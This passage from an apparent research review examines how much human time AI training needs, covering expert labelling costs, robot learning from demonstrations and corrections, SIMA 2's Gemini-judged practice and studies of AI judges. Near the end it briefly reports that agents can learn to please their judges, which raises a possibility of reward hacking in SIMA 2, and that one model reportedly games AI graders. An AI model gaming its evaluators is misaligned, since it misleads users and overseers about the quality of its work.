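In 2017, Christiano and colleagues could budget for feedback at the US minimum wage. As language models have improved, developers have needed judges who know more than the models do, and these cost far more. The Financial Times, in a profile summarised by Ben's Bites, reported that the recruitment company Mercor pays about 30,000 experts an average of $95 an hour to train AI models, with radiologists earning up to $375. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Some of the work pays much less, and Mercor gives a range of $12 to more than $200 an hour for AI trainers.

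Mercor pays its contractors about $2 million a day, which at $95 an hour buys 21,000 person-hours. At that rate, they work as many hours in two and a half days as DeepMind's players did on all of the Playhouse demonstrations. Although each model starts with a large prior, total paid human time has not obviously fallen, and developers now use it for harder tasks.

Human evaluation time includes writing demonstrations as well as judging outputs. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering specialist questions, including one about experiments on regulatory DNA. OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. Each question took about two hours, so one demonstration cost about $200, roughly 150 times the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues gave for a human preference example.

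Active selection is most attractive for specialist work, where each comparison is expensive. If an expert on $95 an hour needs ten minutes per comparison, cutting the number of comparisons from 200,000 to 20,000 reduces the cost from $3.2 million to about $320,000, before the recruiter's share. At $1.30 per comparison, the same cut saves $234,000, and the extra computing needed to generate and select answers could use up a larger share of the saving. But the experiments by Asghari, Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues all used AI judges and mostly general requests, so they don't show whether active selection would save as many comparisons when the judges are doctors or lawyers.

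## Physical robots: demonstrations first, then practice with human corrections

A physical robot takes up human time whenever it practises, whereas a language model can write thousands of answers before anyone reads one. The robot can't run faster than real time, and after most attempts someone has to put the parts back where they started. Baker and colleagues gave their Minecraft agents 27 years of play in about six days by running many copies of the game. Ninety-six robots working day and night would need more than three months to get as much experience, and people would have to look after them throughout.

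A robot that acts at random can also break things. To train robot arms to assemble computer parts, Luo, Xu and colleagues (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) needed a low-level controller safe enough for the arms to try random actions while touching delicate components.

Failed attempts on a robot therefore take human time even if a program scores them, so the DeepMind group's case for demonstrations should be stronger for robots than for Minecraft or mathematics. Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing robots with and without human help.

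### Twenty demonstrations and a supervisor

Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, learns each task separately. The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, stretching a timing belt over two pulleys, and using a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower. For most tasks, training has three steps:

1. An operator steers the robot by remote control to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart, and during practice it gives a reward when the task is complete and nothing otherwise.
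2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, corrects the mistake and hands control back.

The learning algorithm draws half of each batch of training data from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's practice. It treats the demonstrations as experience that contains rewards and learns from them which actions lead to success, rather than cloning them first. The robot therefore has no behavioural prior in the strict sense, but the demonstrations still save it from having to find its first success by chance.

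The resulting policies succeeded in every test attempt. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, and the timing belt task took 6. Luo and colleagues also measured the effect of less human input on three tasks.

| Human input | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
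| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows a kind of comparison that the DeepMind group never made in its playhouse, although here a program gave the reward. Agents that started from scratch never succeeded. They might have got further with a person judging them, because the program gave no credit for moving the card closer to the slot. The experiment also removed demonstrations and corrections together and never tested corrections alone, so the results don't show whether demonstrations are still necessary when a supervisor can take over.

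Demonstrations without corrections were not enough for the memory card or the dashboard, even with about ten times the usual number, probably because people seldom demonstrate mistakes. If the robot pushes too hard, the card tilts in its gripper, and a skilled operator's recordings may contain no example of how to recover. A supervisor can show the robot what to do when this happens. Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping an object, which happens so quickly that corrections are hard to give.

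Cloning the demonstrations first did not reliably help. Luo and colleagues tried a method that learns adjustments to a cloned policy, using 200 demonstrations. It succeeded in 97% of flipping attempts but never in the other two tasks, where cloning worked poorly. Having to stay close to a clone that can't do the task can hold a robot back. The Atari agents had a milder version of this problem in Enduro.

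Demonstrations took very little of the human time. An attempt at the memory-card task lasts at most ten seconds, so 20 demonstrations contain less than four minutes of movement, while the supervised practice took an hour and a half.

### Practice for a general-purpose robot model

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead starts with one model that has learned many tasks from demonstrations, then has it practise the ones it needs to do well. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the model of the same name and its training method, RECAP.

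The model is a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and language instructions to robot actions (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*). Physical Intelligence started with a network already trained on images and text. It then trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, roughly the scale of DeepMind's Playhouse demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of the particular task.

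Only then does the robot start to practise. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert watches and takes over when necessary. The reward at step t is

- r_t = 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- r_t = −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- r_t = −1 at every other step

A success is therefore worth more the sooner it comes, and the robot can learn to work faster without anyone judging its speed.

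A second network, the value function V, predicts the reward still to come from what the robot currently observes, o_t. In an attempt that is going to succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. RECAP then estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went over the next 50 steps than the value function had predicted:

A_t = (r_t + … + r_{t+49}) + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

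Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts another 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. (The real system rescales these numbers for each task.)

MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH also learned from advantages, but a trainer had to supply them while the agent acted. RECAP calculates them from one verdict per attempt. The robot receives 50 commands per second, so the verdict on a 200-second attempt at making espresso covers 10,000 steps.

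RECAP next labels each action as positive or negative. The threshold usually makes about 40% of the practice data positive, and every action by an expert who has taken over counts as positive. The policy learns to predict all the recorded actions, including the negative ones, but its input contains each action's label, written as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot is deployed, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

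For example, suppose a robot picks up shirts by the collar 20% of the time and by the hem 80% of the time. If 80% of the collar grips and 30% of the hem grips are positive, then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of all grips are positive. Collar grips make up (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 40% of those, so asking for a positive action doubles the chance of a collar grip from 20% to 40%.

This method makes good actions more common only if they already appear in the data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore only through randomness in the policy and experts taking over. They consider this reasonable when the policy already acts sensibly after imitation, the condition the DeepMind group wanted developers to meet before bringing in evaluators.

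The table shows how much practice each task took. The last column assumes every attempt lasted as long as the time limit for success, so it probably overestimates the total.

| Task | Unaided attempts | Attempts with corrections | Time limit | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 200 seconds | 33 |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | 500 seconds | 102 |
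| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | 200 seconds | 47 |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 | 720 | 600 seconds | 320 |

Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for varied laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. For boxes, output fell after the first round of practice, then rose to about twice its original level after the second.

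On T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded almost every time before it practised, so it could learn little from verdicts of success or failure. Two rounds of unaided practice still raised its output by 50%. The time an attempt takes is still informative when failures are rare, and a clock records it without human effort.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which it often got wrong after training on demonstrations alone. Two rounds of RECAP raised its success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues present this as learning without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test, so it's unclear how much the robot learned from unaided practice.

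Every robot in these experiments started with demonstrations, so the results show what practice adds to a strong prior but not how much human time the prior saved.

### Ninety-six robots sharing their practice

If an expert has to watch every robot, doubling the fleet doubles the number of experts needed. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, tried to avoid this by letting robots learn from one another's successes. They used up to 96 AgiBot robots on five tasks: arranging flowers, folding clothes, charging a phone, assembling a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

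Yu and colleagues first trained π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on demonstrations of each task. The model then practised on several robots while operators watched and took over when necessary, and it learned to imitate what the operators did. This method, called HG-DAgger, is a version of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger in which the expert decides when to step in.

In the next stage, operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure but gave no new demonstrations or corrections. The system pooled the successful attempts from the whole fleet. All the robots on a task shared one policy, which trained by imitating those successes. After a failure, the system compared up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end with the successful attempts and found the ten most similar stretches. The policy then trained on those stretches more often. If one robot knocked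 over the lid of the phone box, the shared policy could learn from another robot that had put the lid on properly.

Choosing successes in this way was essential. With 16 robots, the phone-packing policy reached 87%. When it trained on randomly chosen successes instead, it reached only 64%, lower than before the fleet practice began.

Two robots that had contributed no training data tested each policy, with 120 attempts per task.

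| Training | Average over five tasks | Packing a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 36.3% | 1.7% |
| Demonstrations, then corrections | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Both, then RECAP | 85.8% | 75.0% |
| Both, then fleet practice | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| People steering the robots | 80.7% | 75.0% |

In phone packing, the amount of information a verdict could carry rose and then fell as the robot improved. After demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 2 of 120 attempts, so a verdict carried at most 0.12 bits. Corrections raised the limit to 0.74 bits. After fleet practice, the robot failed in 2 of 120 attempts, and the limit fell back to 0.12 bits. The fleet stage also needed the corrections because it imitates only successful attempts, and a policy that never succeeded would give it nothing to imitate.

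The comparison with RECAP is less one-sided than the table suggests once the number of attempts is taken into account. Yu and colleagues ran only one round of RECAP, and for phone packing they gave it 458 new attempts along with 978 from the correction stage. The 96 robots in fleet practice made 9,834 attempts, or about 102 each. If smaller fleets worked at the same pace, four robots would have made about 410 attempts and eight about 820. Fleet practice reached 51% with four robots and 71% with eight, both below RECAP's 75%. RECAP therefore seems to have learned more from each new attempt, perhaps because it also reused the older ones and received some new corrections. With all 96 robots, fleet practice got better results than RECAP, using many more attempts but no further expert actions.

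Adding robots helped far less consistently when the policy learned from corrections. For stool assembly, HG-DAgger reached 80% with eight robots but only 63% with 16. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may not have been able to monitor and correct so many robots well, although the data also differed in other ways. HG-DAgger also started from a policy trained only on demonstrations, while fleet practice started from one that had already learned from corrections.

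### The cost of watching

Unlike demonstrations and verdicts, corrections provide an expert's actions in situations created by the robot's own mistakes. They address covariate shift directly, and the expert has to steer only when the robot goes wrong. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the share of time under human control fell to zero as the robots improved.

Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method needs less human supervision than imitation with corrections. But the share counts only the time the operator spends steering and leaves out the time spent watching. Over H hours of practice, an operator who steers for a fraction f of the time spends f × H hours steering. An operator who watches m robots at once spends H/m hours per robot on supervision. As the robot improves, f falls, but supervision time falls only if the operator can watch more robots or stop watching.

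Watching several robots becomes easier as they improve. If each of five robots needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need help at once about 8% of the time. One operator may be enough for all five if waiting for help only causes a failed attempt, but relying on one operator may be too risky if waiting can result in a broken part.

None of the three main studies reports how many person-hours people spent watching the robots. For HIL-SERL, the training times are a reasonable estimate because the operator supervised the practice, which took 90 minutes for the memory card and six hours for the timing belt. Amin and colleagues count attempts but not the hours that people spent supervising, labelling or resetting. Yu and colleagues don't give the number of operators. A newer study, *ReF-HIL* (2026), also starts each task with 20 demonstrations and then has people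 correct the robot. It measures success and human intervention, but intervention is again a better measure of steering than of watching.

For phone packing, the correction stage produced 978 successful attempts, and people controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded time. At two and a half minutes per attempt, a rough estimate is 41 hours of robot time, with people steering for about 24 of them. Failed attempts and resets would add to this.

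The 96-robot run lasted just under seven working hours, or 660 robot-hours. With one supervisor per robot, as in the correction stage, it would have taken 660 person-hours. If labelling each attempt and resetting the scene took 30 seconds, that work took 82 person-hours for the 9,834 attempts. The total must be higher, because operators also monitored safety and dealt with 30 faults on 22 robots. But unless that extra work took hundreds of hours, removing corrections saved most of the human time in this stage.

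Corrections also vary in quality. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the robot's work, and that even experts can't take over consistently or use corrections to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because the robot had become almost as fast as the expert, which made it hard to correct. When Yu and colleagues had six operators pack phones by remote control, the best two succeeded in 95% of attempts and the worst in 25%.

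RECAP treats every correction as a good action. This is risky because corrections are not always improvements, as *Q-OIL* found with a simulated robot, though Physical Intelligence's operators may have been more skilled than the people in that study.

Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly making long corrections that finish the task, especially early in training, because the learning algorithm then overestimates how well the robot is doing. It may rate a bad position highly because the operator succeeded from there, even though the robot could not have. Short corrections avoid this by leaving the robot to finish the task, but the operator still has to keep watching.

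Fleet practice removes the need for experts who can take over from the robot, but it still requires people to label attempts and tidy up. An AI model might be able to do the labelling, but someone would still have to reset the task by hand, for example by taking the phone back out of the box.

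## SIMA 2 and the use of AI models as judges

A video game can restart from a saved point without human help, so an agent can practise with nobody present if an AI model judges its attempts. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that does this. The team followed the 2020 argument by training the agent on human behaviour before rewarding it, but used programs and other AI models for most of the judging.

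SIMA 1 (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), from 2024, learned to follow short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of 3D games. It learned language only from the text attached to its gameplay recordings, so it could follow only instructions that used words from that text. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and can follow instructions in French or German even though all its gameplay data was in English. Because of Gemini's general training, people do not have to record a demonstration for every way of wording a request.

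### Gameplay first, then tasks that a program can check

The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini, and trained it to imitate people in seven commercial games and three research worlds, including the Playhouse. The agent's input is the same screen a player sees, and its output is key presses and mouse movements written as text.

For most of the gameplay recordings, people either played alone and described their actions afterwards or worked in pairs, with one person watching the screen and giving instructions while the other played. Playing alone takes half as many person-hours per hour of recording, not counting the time spent on descriptions, but a description written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do. A larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings, so that the agent would learn to talk while it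 played.

The team mixed some of Gemini's non-gameplay training data into this stage to preserve its general abilities. The finished agent still scored 8 to 20% lower than the original model on tests of programming, mathematics and science.

In the reward training that came next, each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked the result. Contractors explored the games from random points and suggested tasks. The team found more by running its checking programs over the existing recordings to find moments when a player had achieved something. It then dropped any task that a person couldn't finish within the time limit, which probably also removed many tasks that the agent would always have failed.

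SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 in the worlds it had trained in, and came close to experienced players working under the same time limits. Those limits favoured the agent, since some were as short as three seconds and people did better without them. SIMA 2 differed from SIMA 1 in its base model, data and training, so this comparison can't separate their contributions.

### How far a general model gets without gameplay

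The team also tested Gemini models that had not trained on the gameplay data. Despite considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of attempts and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. General training was not enough for competent play in 2025.

Flash-Lite's 3.2% success rate was still a much better start than random behaviour. At that rate, an evaluator sees one success every 31 attempts on average, and each verdict provides up to 0.20 bits of information. Suppose gameplay recordings raise the rate to 60% and each attempt takes a minute to judge. The recordings would then save about 490 hours of watching per 1,000 successes, compared with 16,600 hours for an agent that starts at one success in 1,000. General training may therefore have removed most of the waste that the 2020 argument describes. But Flash-Lite's successes probably came mostly from the easiest requests, and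 the team didn't try reward training without the recordings, so the actual saving is unknown.

General models have since become much better at controlling bodies. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models wrote code to operate a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and the next two models succeeded in 43 and 41. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. The models did much worse at household work. In 90 episodes of loading a dishwasher, they got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

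These scores aren't comparable with the 3.2% and 7.0%, because the tasks are different and SIMA 2 has to react at the speed of a game. The models' developers may also have trained them on recordings of robots. Still, the low Gemini scores are no longer a good guide to what a general model can do. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every dedicated robot policy in its index, although most of the real-robot tasks it covers remain unsolved.

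Results also depend on how the model controls the robot. In earlier tests, the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The prior knowledge can therefore be in the controller instead of the model that makes the decisions, and such a controller may not have learned from people.

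### Practice in an unfamiliar game

The SIMA Team next tried to improve the agent without new demonstrations. It chose ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, which SIMA 2 had never trained on. People who had played other video games but not this one succeeded in about 32% of their first attempts at a sample of tasks. The agent practised in a loop:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from there.
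2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, following a written rubric that covers completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

Human judgement enters only through the rubric, whose wording the team adjusted until the scores fitted people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small set of recordings. A score out of 100 can give partial credit, as the Playhouse raters did. Because the task setter has information about the agent's performance, it can choose tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, much as playing an equally skilled opponent gives a Go player informative results.

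To test the scoring separately, the team first used a fixed list of tasks chosen by people, such as gathering berries or opening a particular menu. The original SIMA 2 reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it reached 50 on all of them and had a higher average score than people with hours of experience in the game.

The Gemini model that produced these scores had also supplied the rewards, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that model rewards. Its scoring also affects the comparison with human players, who may lose points for unnecessary actions that no human judge would care about, such as glancing around on the way to the berries. The team doesn't report how often the scores agree with human verdicts. The Playroom group's automatic judge was much less accurate than a person. Gemini is far more capable, but that doesn't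 establish its accuracy on ASKA.

A second experiment is more convincing. Gemini chose the tasks as well as scoring them, and the agent practised skills that help a player progress through the game. A person then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour. SIMA 1 and the original SIMA 2 made much less progress. Whether a shelter exists doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement, so reward hacking can't explain this result.

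The team repeated the loop in photorealistic scenes generated by another AI model, Genie 3, with Gemini again doing the scoring. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, and its scores also rose on most tasks in natural scenes that it hadn't practised in.

An automatic judge, as in Minecraft, largely removes the DeepMind group's original reason for starting with demonstrations, but the agent still has to do something worth rewarding. When SIMA 2 started in ASKA, it could already walk, use menus and pick things up, skills it had learned partly from people playing other games. The team didn't run the loop on a Gemini model without that experience, so nobody knows whether such a model would have begun to improve.

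### The human work that remained

People still did a lot of work at every stage except the practice itself.

| Stage | Work by people | Work by programs and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | playing, giving instructions, describing recordings | adding reasoning and dialogue |
| Reward training | suggesting tasks | checking every attempt |
| Practice in ASKA | comparing some recordings, choosing the fixed tasks | proposing other tasks, scoring every attempt |
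| Evaluation | rating videos, playing the same tasks for comparison | checking tasks with a detectable result |

The SIMA Team doesn't report how many person-hours any of this took. Someone also had to write the checking programs. Commercial games don't expose their internal state, so the programs used for evaluation in them rely on clues such as text on the screen. Many requests produce no such clue, and for those the team showed each video to five people, because raters didn't always agree.

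Having five people rate each video takes five times as much human time as having one person do it, but it reduces an error that rating more videos can't. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time and an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts. With one rater per video, the agent's measured success rate would be about 82%, however many videos people watched. With a majority vote of five raters who make mistakes independently, it would be about 89%. During training, it would usually be better to use the five ratings on five different attempts, because each new attempt brings new information.

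### Why better agents need more expensive judgements

Watching SIMA 2 attempt a task at normal speed takes three seconds for the shortest task and up to an hour for building a shelter. As agents improve, people give them longer tasks, so each judgement tends to take longer.

In the break-even formula, the hours a prior saves are proportional to the time per judgement, so if judging takes 60 times as long, a prior that improves the success rate by the same amount saves 60 times as many hours. But longer tasks also take longer to demonstrate, so the balance between demonstrating and judging may barely change. Some long tasks are also quick to judge. For example, anyone can recognise a finished shelter at a glance. Computer code is harder to judge because it can appear to work but contain a mistake that matters only in unusual circumstances, and finding the mistake may require understanding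 the whole change.

Software companies already face this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. Output per developer doubled after ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

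The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after, so careful reviewing didn't double. Approvals without comments roughly doubled, and AI took over much of the remaining reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the AI reviews were good enough, but He and colleagues point out that reversals miss some defects and are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. Their data also can't show how long a person needs to judge a change of a given size, so the study is better evidence that capable AI increases the number of judgements needed than that each one takes longer. Larger changes presumably take longer to check properly, though.

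### Where people have checked AI judges

Developers of language models had started replacing human judges well before SIMA 2. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two answers follows them better. The model's choices replaced human comparisons about harmlessness, while people continued to judge helpfulness. In 2023, Google researchers compared this approach, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with training on human comparisons. Human raters liked the two models' summaries about equally.

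That test had people judge the final product, which not all later work does. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, trained small language models without any preference labels. A second model reads each answer, and the reward for each word, or piece of a word, is

reward = log (probability that the second model gave to that word)

A word that the second model gave a probability of 50% earns a reward of −0.69, and one it gave 5% earns −3.0. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5 to 71.4% of comparisons, but other AI models judged those comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the answers. The reward also measures how predictable an answer is, which is only loosely related to whether it is right. For one of the trained models, even a second model with random settings produced a win rate of 55.8%,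 compared with 70.0% for the best second model, so part of the improvement didn't depend on good judgement.

AI judges can be useful on expert work without being a substitute for people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and human reviewers missed, 81.8% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper far more often than two people did (an overlap of 20.9% compared with 3.4%). This matters because showing a video to five people works when they make different mistakes, as people tend to, and five similar AI models may all make the same one.

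AI judges do worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety experiments, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong, consistent preferences. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

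With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60%, so Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. If the chance of a mistake is the same for every pair, a judge that is right 60% of the time provides 0.03 bits per comparison and one that is right 77% of the time provides 0.22, over seven times as much. Asking the same model seven times wouldn't make up the difference, because it would mostly give the same answer. The human figure is also favourable, since Baig and colleagues had removed the pairs the experts disagreed on.

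AI does much better at research when an experiment can show whether an idea works. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had AI models and 24 human experts design series of experiments on eight AI research problems and scored the outcomes numerically. The best model used less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, chose problems in AI models that public benchmarks could measure, such as deception, so that nobody had to judge whether a fix worked. They asked AI agents to reduce these problems, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. A model can therefore be very good at producing research and still judge untested proposals poorly.

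One compromise is to use people only for doubtful cases. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on comparisons labelled by a lightweight model that measures how well an image matches a written description of the task. Their system accepts a label that fits what the reward model has learned so far and reverses one that strongly contradicts it. It sends some of the cases in between to a more reliable judge, which can be a person or a larger AI model. This reduced the number of labels needed from the reliable judge by 50 to 80%. If that judge is a person, the reduction in hours would probably be smaller, because the remaining cases are the hard ones.

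None of these studies compared AI and human verdicts on an agent's attempts at tasks lasting an hour or more, where replacing human judges would save the most time. The comparison would itself take a lot of human time. Estimating an agreement rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 attempts. With five raters per attempt, that is three and a half person-hours for ten-second clips and 1,250 person-hours for hour-long ones. Developers would also need to repeat the comparison from time to time, since an agent can learn to produce whatever its judge rates highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) has the impression that one current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is very good at giving AI graders what they rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.
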